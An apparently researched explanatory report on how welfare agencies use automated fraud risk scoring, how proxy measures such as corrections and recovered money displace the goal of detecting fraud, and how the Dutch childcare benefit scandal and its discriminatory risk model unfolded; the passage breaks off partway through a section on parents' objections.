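# Proxy objectives and oversight failure in welfare fraud risk scoring

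## How benefit agencies look for fraud, and how a measure replaces the goal

Welfare fraud risk scoring uses computer rules and statistical models to select benefit claims for an agency's staff to check. It is one of several types of automated control, which also include comparing government databases and calculating debts. The OECD (2025) lists fraud detection among the common uses of AI in its members' social protection systems. In several countries, especially the Netherlands and Australia, agencies using automated controls spent years pursuing large numbers of people who had not deceived anyone. The agencies measured things that were easier to count than fraud, such as corrections made or money recovered, and used those counts to guide their decisions.

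### Claiming, paying and checking

The amount of a means-tested benefit depends on what a household earns, owns and needs. The claimant fills in a form about income, rent, savings, children and who lives at the address. Staff or software apply the rules to the answers, and payments begin. After that, the agency relies largely on the claimant to report changes.

Many agencies also pay before anyone can know the final facts. A parent with irregular shifts might declare an expected income in January, then pick up extra hours in November. By December the household has received more than the rules allow, although every statement was honest when the parent made it. Britain's former Tax Credits produced overpayments during the year as part of their design, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits the UK's benefits department.

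Checking a claim after it has been approved is slow for both the agency and the claimant. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Review to re-examine existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low earnings or none. Claimants have two weeks to send in evidence before they risk having their payments suspended, and they then answer questions by telephone. Agents complete roughly one case each per day, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP pays benefits to about 24 million people and cannot check them all at that rate, so it has to choose which claims to review.

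Agencies have good reason to choose carefully which claims to check. The OECD's *Countering Fraud in Social Benefit Programmes* argues that fraud takes money away from essential services and well-meaning recipients. Organised criminals commit some of it, and DWP stopped one large attack of this kind in 2020-21. Taxpayers who believe that cheating is easy may also stop supporting the benefit. Random checks would treat everyone alike, but where most claimants are honest, they would mostly intrude on honest people. Selection can do better, as DWP found with a model it uses on requests for advance payments, which was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

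### Overpayment, error and fraud

An overpayment is any benefit paid above what the rules allow, whatever the cause. An error is a wrong or missing statement, by the claimant or the agency, without intent to deceive. Fraud is an overpayment obtained by deliberate deception. Criminal laws differ in detail, but the OECD finds that they share a core definition of fraud as knowingly misrepresenting or concealing a fact for gain, to somebody else's detriment.

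The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 3.2% of British benefit spending in 2025-26, or £9.9 billion, was overpaid. Fraud made up 2.2% of spending, claimants' errors 0.6% and official errors 0.4%. Overpayment is more common when measured by claims instead of money, with 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims overpaid, many of them presumably by modest sums.

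The distinction between fraud and error is less precise than the published figures imply. DWP classes an overpayment as fraud where there is evidence of fraud "or a suspicion of fraudulent intent", so the category includes unproven cases. Since 2018-19 the National Audit Office has also disputed the line between claimant error and official error, objecting that DWP blames some claimants for misreporting income from other benefits when DWP's own records show what those benefits are. Complicated rules lead claimants to make mistakes that cause underpayments as well as overpayments. In 2025-26 claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion through their own mistakes and omissions, which is hard to explain as dishonesty.

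### Four tools

*Data matching* compares records about the same person in two databases, such as the earnings a claimant declared and the earnings the tax authority has on record. A mismatch does not show which record is wrong, or whether the two cover the same period. Sometimes the matching also fails to link records that belong to the same person. At one British service centre, National Audit Office auditors saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to connect a claimant's files.

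*Hand-written rules* are conditions that officials choose and can read, such as "check the award if a child has turned 16 and may have left school". Targeted Case Review uses simple rules like this to find cases, and adds some randomly chosen cases to catch new kinds of error.

*Trained risk models* are built by a learning algorithm rather than from conditions that people write. The algorithm searches past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels, for combinations of inputs that went with a bad outcome. The model then gives each new claim a risk score, which ranks it by how likely a check is to find something wrong. The agency sets a threshold, and any claim that scores above it is flagged, meaning that someone will check it. DWP's model for advance payments, in use since May 2022, works this way. A high score pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who makes the decision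 without knowing whether the referral came from the model.

A score of this kind flags a claim but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a model for American food benefits that estimates the probability that a payment is wrong, using household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the size of the benefit and the time since the last approval. The reviewer still has to find the error, if there is one.

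*Automatic debt calculation* goes further than selecting claims. Software works out what a person should have received, subtracts that from what they received, and presents the difference as a debt. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and calculated debts from averaged income, was this type of tool, not a risk score. It belongs in the same history because it also substituted an estimate of people's earnings for their actual earnings, and money to be recovered for correct payment.

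### Proxy objectives and proxy variables

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an institution or a model optimizes in place of the actual goal. An agency cannot count deception directly, because deception depends on what a person intended, but it can count mismatches, corrections, repayment demands and pounds. Agencies adopt these measures because each has some connection with fraud. Problems start when that connection weakens and agencies keep using the measures anyway.

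A proxy variable is a different thing, although the names are confusingly close. It is an input, such as language skill, that carries information about a protected trait, such as ethnic origin. An agency could strip every such input out of its model and still be hunting for form errors under the name of fraud. Equally, it could train on flawless records of real fraud and still send its checks mostly to one ethnic group. (Definitions of a fair spread of checks compete with one another, as Amsterdam learned when it tried to build a fair model.)

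Goodhart's law describes what happens to proxy objectives under pressure. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the law to a paper he gave in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had set targets for measures of the money supply that moved steadily with inflation, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the relationship then broke down in most cases. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the law in this wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

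At about the same time, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell was writing about how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

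The laws overlap, but they draw attention to different people. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician who trains a scoring formula on unmanipulated records and then publishes it. The people it scores can alter their data at a cost, and they most alter the inputs with the most weight, so the predictions drift. Agencies keep their models secret partly because they worry that fraudsters will learn the system in this way. Campbell's example of the employment office better explains what went wrong in welfare, because the people who distorted the measure in that office were the ones doing the measuring.

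A measure can replace the goal without anyone acting in bad faith. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the problem as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose G is the fraud a check would stop, and ξ is everything else that raises a claim's score. An agency that picks the claims with the highest M then selects for both high G and high ξ. If very large values of ξ are common enough compared with very large values of G, M and G move in opposite directions among the top-ranked claims, so when the agency selects more strictly by M, each check stops less fraud on average.

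### Where the substitution happens

A measure can replace the goal in the records a model learns from, the figure an agency uses to judge its checks, or the savings a government has promised.

Labels come from whatever an administration has recorded. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a research model that labeled people 1 if they had "received a claim to repay unlawful social welfare" and 0 otherwise. A repayment demand does not show whether anyone lied. The paper acknowledges that some people labeled 0 should have been labeled 1, because outcomes are known only for cases that someone investigated. Rotterdam's model had the same problem, which is known as selective labels. The model therefore learns to predict repayment demands, even if its output is called a fraud score.

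A broad label does no harm if the people using it remember what it measures. The food benefit model in Chohlas-Wood's simulation predicts whether a payment is wrong by more than $56, in either direction and regardless of who made the mistake. This suits the model's purpose, because from October 2027 American states whose payment error rate reaches 6% will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, and that rate counts mistakes of every kind. The label would become a proxy for fraud only if a state began to treat high-scoring households as suspects.

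The performance figure that agencies quote most often is the hit rate, the share of flagged claims in which a check finds what the agency counts as a success. In Targeted Case Review, success means that the claim was incorrect for any reason. The hit rate in 2024-25 was 20%, against the 24% that DWP had expected. The rate was also 24% in a random sample of claims that DWP checked for its annual statistics, higher than among the targeted claims. DWP told the National Audit Office that this comparison is of limited use, because the programme looks for larger errors while the sample records anything above 10p. According to DWP's own analysis, targeting finds more error, by about 12 percentage points. DWP's explanation is plausible, but it also means that the hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the agency counts as a success.

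Counting every correction alike also gives a unit with a quota a reason to look for honest mistakes, which are often easier to find than lies. Chohlas-Wood also simulates a language model that reads case files, and assumes it could catch wages that a caseworker had mistyped from a payslip, but not income from a job that the claimant never mentioned.

Savings targets are the furthest removed from the individual claim. DWP's main measure of its work against fraud and error is an estimate of benefit spending saved. This combines past overpayments found, discounted for debts that DWP will not recover, with future overpayments prevented, which depend on an assumption about how long each would otherwise have lasted. For 2024-25 the target was £1.7 billion, and DWP reported saving £2.0 billion. But it had revised its assumptions the year before, so the same overpayment now added more to the total.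 The assumptions also cover indirect effects, such as when DWP suspects that someone closed a claim because a check had begun. Some of those people will have been claiming fraudulently, but DWP would count the saving in the same way if an entitled claimant closed a claim because they could not face the paperwork.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a better measure in its random sample, because specialists check those claims whether or not anything looks suspicious. But even a sound statistic can be read too hopefully. In May 2026 a ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), presented a fall in the overpayment rate from 3.3% to 3.2% as "continued progress", although DWP stated in the statistics themselves that the change in the overall rate was not statistically significant. The evidence for a longer-term fall is stronger. In its *Welfare trends report* (2026),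 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows the Universal Credit overpayment rate falling from 14.7% of spending in 2021-22 to 8.5% in 2025-26. The OBR also warns that there is limited evidence on what drives such trends, so it would be rash to credit the whole fall to better checks.

### A worked example

An invented agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all claims in which the thing sought is present. The agency's model is fairly good. It flags 80% of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, which makes 1,600, and only 5% of the other 98,000, which makes 4,900. Staff therefore have 6,500 flagged claims to check, and the chance that any one of them is fraudulent is

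0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%.

Three in four flags fall on people who committed no fraud, because they far outnumber those who did. The model is still far better than random checks, which would have to cover 80,000 claims to find 1,600 frauds. The other 78,400 claims would belong to people who had committed no fraud.

Suppose that 2,600 of the 4,900 contain a form error, such as a missing signature, a wrong date or a payslip from the wrong month. The remaining 2,300 are false positives in the strict sense, flagged claims with nothing wrong in them. The agency decides to count any correction as a success.

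| Flagged claims | Number | Successes if only fraud counts | Successes if any correction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Form error, no fraud | 2,600 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Nothing wrong | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6,500 | 1,600 (25%) | 4,200 (65%) |

The reported hit rate has risen from about 25% to about 65%, but the agency has not found any more cases of fraud. Someone who sees only the 65% and takes it to mean fraud will also overestimate how common fraud is among claimants. With this model, a true hit rate of 64% would require a base rate of 10%, which is five times the actual rate.

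So far, only the bookkeeping has changed. The agency's behavior changes once managers ask for a higher hit rate, or engineers retrain the model with "correction made" as the label. Suppose the next version also flags 6,500 claims, of which 800 are fraudulent and 4,400 contain form errors. The reported hit rate rises to 80%, but the number of frauds found falls by half. If the agency also treats a correction as evidence of bad faith, 4,400 people who made a mistake on a form face the suspicion, and perhaps the penalties, that the law intended for people who commit fraud.

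### Who should notice

Checks inside government make up internal oversight, and checks from outside the agency make up external oversight. Between them runs claimant feedback: what complaints, objections, appeals and silence tell an agency about its own mistakes. In the invented agency, any of these people could have caught the gap between 25% and 65%:

- Caseworkers and their managers, who see the flagged claims one by one and can tell a slip from a lie, provided that the system lets them record the difference.
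- Government lawyers, who can advise before launch whether the law permits the calculation, the debt or the penalty.
- Internal auditors, who can ask what the hit rate counts and work it out again with fraud alone.
- Claimants, when they complain, object or appeal. Their silence is ambiguous, since people who owe nothing may still pay up because they are frightened or cannot follow the letter.
- Judges in tribunals and courts, who can cancel one person's debt or rule against a whole system.
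- Ombudsmen, data protection regulators and outside auditors, who can compare many files and look for a pattern.
- Members of parliament and journalists, who can press for figures that the agency has not published.

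## The Dutch childcare benefit: small errors, full repayment and a risk model, 2005–2019

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit that refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the risk model that officials later used on the benefit, puts the refund at up to 96% of costs for a low-income household and 33.3% for a high-income one. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was then part of the tax authority. It paid the benefit in advance based on estimated income and set the final amount after the year ended, so even careful parents could expect some correction.

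Most of those corrections should have been small. They became ruinous because of how the agency interpreted the law, and it had settled on that interpretation more than three years before it had a risk model.

### All or nothing

The Childcare Act required a written contract with details such as the hourly rate, the number of hours, the child's date of birth and a signature. It did not say what should happen if one of these was missing or if parents had paid only part of their own contribution, so the agency had to decide. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, into thirty years of fraud policy, traces the agency's decision to a memo that an employee wrote in December 2009.

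The employee first argued that the benefit is legally a contribution towards costs, so by definition a parent who bears no costs cannot be entitled to it. The second argument was about how the benefit is calculated. If a childminder waives the parents' own contribution, the agency subtracts that amount from the costs and pays a percentage of the rest, which leaves the parents a new, smaller contribution to pay. If they do not pay that either, the costs fall again, and so on until the benefit drops below €24, which is too little for the agency to pay out.

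This regress ends after one recalculation, unless the childminder also reimburses the parent for the repayment. If a parent is billed €10,000 for care at a 96% refund, passes on the €9,600 of benefit and adds nothing, the care really cost €9,600. The agency could recalculate the benefit as 96% of that, which is €9,216, and reclaim the difference of €384. After repaying it, the parent has borne €384 of a €9,600 bill, which is the 4% that a 96% refund leaves the parent to pay.

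The state's lawyer advised the agency that same month to assess the circumstances of each case, though he also thought it defensible to set a benefit provisionally at zero and let the parents prove their costs. The agency took a harsher approach, setting the benefit for the year at zero and reclaiming all of it when parents could not show that they had paid their full contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule from 2011. The agency and the court also read a second law as leaving no discretion over recovery, so parents had to repay everything they had received above the revised amount.

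As a hypothetical example, two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare, and neither can prove that it paid the last €300 of its own contribution.

| | Low income (96% refund) | High income (one-third refund) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Own contribution due | €600 | €10,000 |
| Contribution not proved | €300 | €300 |
| Repayment if the agency disallows only the €300 | €288 | €100 |
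| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The rule makes both debts fifty times larger, and the poorer family owes almost three times as much as the other for the same gap in its paperwork. A missing signature or a wrong date of birth could have the same result, and the agency could reclaim several years of benefit at once. The Tweede Kamer inquiry reports debts of many tens of thousands of euros, and in some cases more than €100,000.

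### A debt large enough to count as intent

Parents who owed sums like these needed to pay in instalments, but the agency refused instalments to anyone whose file carried the label "intent or gross negligence". The label was meant to record a suspicion that someone had deliberately given wrong information or withheld it. According to Amnesty International, the agency applied it by default to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether these parents had acted intentionally. The agency used the €3,000 threshold to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment arrangements.

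The low-income family in the table is over both thresholds. It had received more than €10,000 because childcare is expensive and its income was low, and it owed more than €3,000 only because of the all-or-nothing rule. The agency turned a small gap into a large debt, then treated the size of that debt as evidence about the parent's intent, without an official having to find that the parent had lied.

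### Whole childcare agencies under suspicion

Many parents found a childminder through a childminding agency, here called a bureau. From 2010 their payments also had to go through the bureau, which kept the records. Parents remained liable for errors in those records, even if the bureau had cheated without their knowledge. Sharon Dijksma, the junior minister responsible, told parliament that parents must repay when a claim did not meet the law, whether or not the bureau had committed fraud.

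The tax authority had a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, that investigated such intermediaries as possible "facilitators" of fraud. Some of its cases came from a joint project with public health inspectors, who normally checked the quality of childcare. The project examined 88 bureaus and passed 14 to CAF. The premise was that a bureau with poor care would probably have bad books too. The investigators who first suggested this link had recommended testing it, but nobody did.

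Once CAF was investigating a bureau, the managers of the benefits agency decided to stop the benefits of all its clients, before any official had looked at what the individual families had done. The families then had to provide documents to prove that they were entitled. This was much less precise than a risk score, which at least ranks claims one by one.

Officials also grouped people by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, according to Amnesty International, which cites the Dutch data protection authority. The people in the original alert made up at most 2.5% of those investigated.

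### Fraud work that had to pay for itself

The coalition that took office in 2010 had promised €180 million in savings from tougher action on benefit fraud. Civil servants told the new social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, that between 90% and 97% of people on the main benefits complied with the duty to report their earnings, and that the rest included people who had misunderstood the rules. Kamp did not believe the problem was so small. The tax authority forecast that fraud work on the childcare benefit would bring in €10 million a year. That was too little to reach the total, so the finance ministry and the prime minister's department pressed for more, and the figure became €25 million. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found no calculation showing how the higher figure would be reached.

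On 21 April 2013, the TV programme *Brandpunt* reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the Dutch benefit system, and there was an uproar in parliament and the press. Four days later, senior tax officials decided to bring forward a risk model that the consultancy Deloitte had presented earlier that month. They had planned to try it out in a pilot. Staff developed, tested and launched the model over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April, without writing a functional design or assessing the implications for data protection.

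That summer the government also agreed that the ministries funding childcare benefit and rent benefit would together transfer €33 million a year for the extra checks, including €25 million to the benefits agency. In return, the ministries expected to save at least as much in benefits that the agency did not pay out. The agency hired about 100 people for four new teams, which mainly handled claims selected by the risk model. From 2014 to 2018 it had to account for the yield in a "fraud monitor".

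The teams found little fraud but still had to earn back their cost. Benefits cut because of a mistake counted towards the target just as much as those cut because of a lie, so the teams concentrated on finding incorrect claims. Money had become the proxy objective, and the all-or-nothing rule made it far easier to collect. With families like the low-income one in the table, the agency would need to set about 1,740 benefits to zero to collect €25 million. If it had disallowed only the missing €300 each time, it would have needed to reduce about 87,000 benefits.

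In September 2018 the yield was behind target, so managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on people who received more than €20,000 a year. The agency called this group "high benefit, high risk", a category borrowed from sales tax collection. A large refund may be a reasonable warning sign for a business, but a large childcare benefit mostly indicates that a parent has a low income. Monique van de Bospoort, a member of the management team, told the inquiry that any group of claims contains some incorrect ones, and that the agency could book a higher amount in this group.

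The agency staffed some of these checks with people from the department that handled objections. In December it postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks, which also moved any refunds into the following year's figures. Van de Bospoort said the managers already wanted the target dropped, but thought they would be in a better position to ask for this if they met it first.

A government advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner later compared the arrangement to an official who has to top up his salary from the fines he imposes. The committee wrote that this is corruption in an individual and produces a kind of moral corruption in an institution. The comparison is apt, though the arrangement could work this way without anyone at the agency being dishonest. The agency told the ministries that its measured yield fell as it got better at preventing incorrect claims.

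### How the risk model worked

The agency ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, for both rent benefit and childcare benefit. The finance ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022) sets out the procedure, which had four steps:

1. Someone applied for a benefit or reported a change, and the agency's computer system produced a draft decision.
2. Before that month's payments went out, the model read the draft decisions and gave each a risk score, based on several dozen indicators.
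3. The agency sent the drafts with the highest scores to officials and let the low-scoring ones through automatically.
4. An official checked the claim against the law, often after asking for documents, and then approved, changed or stopped the benefit.

Officials, not the model, therefore decided who was entitled to the benefit. But they could not see why a claim had scored highly, so they began each check knowing only that something was supposed to be wrong. New applicants received no money until the check was over. People who already received a benefit continued to get the old amount during the check, according to the benefits agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which compared case files from the years when the model was in use.

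Analysts trained the model on past applications that the agency had classed as correct or incorrect. The weights and thresholds changed as these examples changed, so the same family could get a different score from one month to the next. One indicator could also strengthen or weaken the effect of another, and whether a claim was selected depended on how the other claims scored that month. For these reasons, the ministry says it cannot isolate the effect of any single indicator.

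It is unclear how well the agency kept the model up to date. The ministry says the agency adjusted it continually, but Deloitte found in a 2016 presentation that the agency did not retrain the model regularly and that its staff did not understand what the risk scores meant. The Tweede Kamer inquiry received only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

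The labels recorded whether an application was correct, not whether anyone had lied. They probably came from the agency's own checks, in which case they also reflected how strict those checks were and had the selective labels problem.

Experienced staff drew up the indicators during that weekend in April, and nobody tested beforehand whether they predicted anything. One of the cleverer indicators, used for rent benefit, was whether the rent was divisible by ten. Real rents are usually exact to the cent, so a round number suggests that the applicant did not copy it from the lease. Of the selected rent claims, 42% had a round rent, against 6% of all rent claims. A round rent is a good sign that the form was filled in carelessly, but it has hardly anything to do with deceit.

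Other indicators concerned the applicant rather than the form. For childcare benefit, the model used income, whether the applicant had a partner, the hours of care, the distance to the childcare and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch authorities use to identify residents. Recent immigrants typically have newer numbers than people born in the Netherlands. According to the agency's own data protection assessment, the purpose of this indicator was to find out how long someone had been in the country, which makes it an intentional proxy for migration background.

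Such ideas had been around in the agency since at least July 2010, when an official circulated an example scoring sheet for the "high benefit, high risk" group. The sheet gave an applicant 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 if that nationality was Nigerian or Dominican, and 5 for being a single parent, and subtracted 50 for having assets.

### Whom the model selected

By the official count, the agency sent nearly 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people to officials on the strength of the model. About 26,000 of the claims were for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit. For both benefits, officials then cut or stopped the payment in 60 to 70% of cases. The people behind the selected childcare claims were very different from parents in general, as the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* shows with averages for 2015 to 2019:

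| Childcare benefit | Selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the care claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

On these percentages, a parent without Dutch nationality was roughly six times as likely to be selected as a parent with it. That ratio does not isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator, because these parents may also have had lower incomes or newer citizen numbers.

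Low income raised the risk score partly because the benefit refunds a larger share of poorer families' childcare costs. Suppose a poor family and a rich family each have childcare bills of €15,000, and both claim for a tenth more care than they used. The poor family, refunded at 96%, is overpaid €1,440, while the rich family, refunded at one-third, is overpaid €500. The agency wanted to find errors that would lead to large repayments, and a model built for that purpose will give poor families higher scores even if rich families make just as many mistakes. The ministry itself offers this as a partial explanation. It does not account for the citizenship indicator, because citizenship had no effect on how much anyone received.

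### Why so many corrections are not evidence of fraud

In the hit rate of 60 to 70%, a hit meant only that an official had reduced or stopped a benefit, and the case files show that officials sometimes did this with little follow-up. The agency's 2024 comparison included 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. The agency had written to ask for information in 92 of these cases and received no reply or an incomplete one in 88. It sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88.

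The law required the agency to send a reminder and wait until its deadline had passed before stopping a benefit. In some work processes, the agency stopped the benefit in the reminder letter itself. Many of the hits therefore seem to have recorded that a parent did not answer a letter in full. The parent might have been hiding something, but might equally have moved house, been unable to read official Dutch or been waiting for a bureau to supply the papers.

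Officials seldom treated these cases as fraud. Of the 2,400 files in the comparison, half of which the model had selected, they passed six to a fraud team. Yet the agency labelled 3,085 of the 26,054 selected childcare claims (12%) "intent or gross negligence", compared with fewer than 1% of the rent claims. It suggests the difference may arise because it applied the label to any debt above a certain amount. That seems right, because childcare debts were larger and there is no obvious reason why parents with children in daycare would be so much more dishonest than tenants.

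The hit rate also had no baseline. Without a random sample or control group, nobody can tell how many of the claims the model did not select would have failed the same check under the same strict rules. The ministry now recommends using one or the other for models of this kind.

### How much harm the model did

Amnesty International concluded that using the model amounted to racial profiling. It argued that the model gave people without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score, so the authorities subjected them to more checks partly because of where they came from. The government replied that asking whether someone is Dutch is not the same as using their nationality. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since a yes-or-no question about citizenship still sorts people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty described the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

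The Dutch data protection authority had already reached a similar view of the law in July 2020. It found that nationality was used as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and ruled that this use and the searches by nationality for organized fraud were unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these practices and for keeping records of Dutch people's second nationalities. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told the parliamentary inquiry that people do not have to be Dutch to receive the benefit, so the distinction was irrelevant and had no objective justification. The agency permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

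Neither finding shows how many people the model harmed. According to the ministry, the selected people differed from the average on so many indicators that most would probably have been selected even if one of their characteristics had been different. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because citizenship and the age of the citizen number carry much of the same information. If one had been removed, the other would have had a similar effect.

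The agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* is the most detailed attempt to measure consequences. It examined whether officials treated people more harshly after the model had selected them than after other kinds of selection. Caseworkers who had never handled the model's cases went through 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 that it had not, with each group split evenly between childcare and rent benefits. They recorded what officials had done at each step, without judging whether it was right. A professor of social psychology and a professor of statistics reviewed the design and the results.

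For childcare, the comparison group came from the "high benefit, high risk" checks. The treatment was much the same. Officials marked 233 of the model's 600 childcare files, and 186 of the other 600, for manual review of every later change, but they rarely asked for new evidence as a result. Across both benefits, they had telephoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases, compared with 83 of the others. The agency concluded that there were no indications of harsher treatment after selection by the model.

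The comparison for rent benefit failed. Its control group consisted of people whom an official had recently checked and marked for further manual review, so the agency often had their documents already. It had sent a letter asking for information in only 12 of these 600 cases, compared with 423 of the model's 600. The agency admitted afterwards that the group was unsuitable.

The childcare comparison also has limits. For both the model and the control group, the researchers picked fixed numbers of files by outcome, such as 100 in which the benefit had stopped and 100 with a large cut. The sample can therefore be used to compare the steps that led to an outcome, but not how often the outcome occurred. Even if the model's cases had ended in a stopped benefit twice as often, the sample would still have contained 100 from each group. The control group had also gone through a check that picked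 out poor families and applied the same strict rules. Finding that both groups were treated equally harshly does not show that either was treated fairly, and the agency expressly left open whether the selection had been justified.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems. A person's risk of harm depended on how likely the agency was to check them and on what happened during the check. Amnesty and the data protection authority objected to how the model distributed the chance of a check, while the file comparison is about what happened during checks. Someone selected because of a new citizen number may have been treated the same as everyone else the agency checked, but could still have lost a year's benefit that an unchecked Dutch neighbor with the same gap in the paperwork kept.

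The evidence suggests that the model played a limited part in the number of victims. Of the roughly 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 (7%) are recognized victims of the benefits scandal. This understates the risk for parents, because most of the 80,000 claimed rent benefit, whereas the compensation scheme grew out of the childcare benefit. In the sampled childcare files, excluding those chosen because they belonged to victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognized victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the control group. This makes it hard to argue that the model was more dangerous than the cruder check used alongside it. Some 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021, so the 5,500 must be a minority of the victims. The others came to the agency's attention before the model existed or in other ways, such as the investigations of whole bureaus.

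The Tweede Kamer inquiry mainly criticizes the agency for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud. According to the inquiry, the model was originally meant to find applications with a higher chance of mistakes. But the confusion was probably there from the start. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits agency at the time, testified that Deloitte's assignment was to identify applications with a raised risk of errors, fraud or both. In 2013, the government listed the model among its measures against organized fraud.

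Other parts of the government then used the scores as though they measured dishonesty. The agency's screening team added them to tips about abuse, CAF used them to add detail to its own leads, and in 2018 officials agreed to feed them into SyRI, a risk system that combined data from many public bodies. The benefits agency also consulted them when deciding whether to investigate people whose names had come up in work against terrorist financing. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with outside partnerships had not led directly to cuts in anyone's benefits. But the scores should not have been used in such decisions, because a tenant's score could go up if they had rounded off the rent.

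## Why warnings about the Dutch childcare benefit went unheeded for years

The all-or-nothing rule lasted from 2009 to the end of 2019. During that time parents, officials, an ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists warned that the benefits agency was ruining people over small mistakes, and many of these warnings reached someone who could have acted on them. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traces what happened to these warnings. A House committee wrote it after questioning ministers and senior officials under oath that November.

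### Warnings to ministers, 2004–2015

The first warning came from the Council of State in 2004, before the benefit existed. One department of the Council advises on bills, and another is the highest court for disputes about benefits. The advisory department recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the agency depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because it thought an agency with so many payments to make should run like a machine. The Tweede Kamer considered adding a clause itself but dropped the idea.

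By late 2012 the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, had to decide what to do about parents who had used a childcare business called De Appelbloesem. Officials advised him not to reclaim every year's benefit because of the consequences for the parents and the risk of bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be more lenient still and ask only for the parents' own unpaid contributions. On 19 December, the Council of State upheld full recovery. The officials then told Weekers that he no longer had any other legal option, and he accepted this.

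The agency itself chose the strict reading of the law, despite milder advice from the state's lawyer, and then set out to get the courts to confirm it. Once they had, officials treated that reading as something the law imposed on them. They were partly right, because the court's rulings left very little room for a milder approach.

Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, was responsible for childcare policy, and the finance ministry for the payments. In early 2013 Asscher received an official memo about the large sums that the De Appelbloesem parents had to repay, and he asked no further questions. That August his officials called full recovery a very severe penalty for parents whose provider had advertised "free" childcare, because these parents did not know such an offer was forbidden. Victims wrote to him in December 2013 and June 2014. When the subject came up in the Tweede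 Kamer in September 2014, Asscher referred MPs to the finance ministry for a solution.

Tax officials did propose one a few months later. They suggested that parents who had not paid their own contribution should repay only that amount, which would have cut the debt of the low-income family in the earlier example from €14,400 to €300. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported the idea and was willing to raise it with Asscher if their officials could not agree. In 2015 it became clear that the social affairs officials did not want the change. Wiebes's officials did not bring it up again, and he did not ask about it.

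Asscher's ministry was then working on a different system, in which the state would pay childcare providers directly. This might have prevented such debts, but it did nothing for parents who already had them, and the cabinet abandoned it in 2018.

Senior tax officials also knew by 2015 that stopping benefits for whole groups would hit innocent parents. They made a note to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of an approach in which 80% of the parents were supposedly in the wrong and 20% in the right. Nobody had data to support these percentages. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes testified that he could not remember hearing about it.

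### Why so few parents objected

Peter Veld, who ran the tax authority when it adopted the group approach, told the committee that people had to be able to get wrong decisions corrected. That was a reasonable condition, but it made the approach depend on the objection procedure, in which parents first asked the agency to reconsider and could then appeal to a court.

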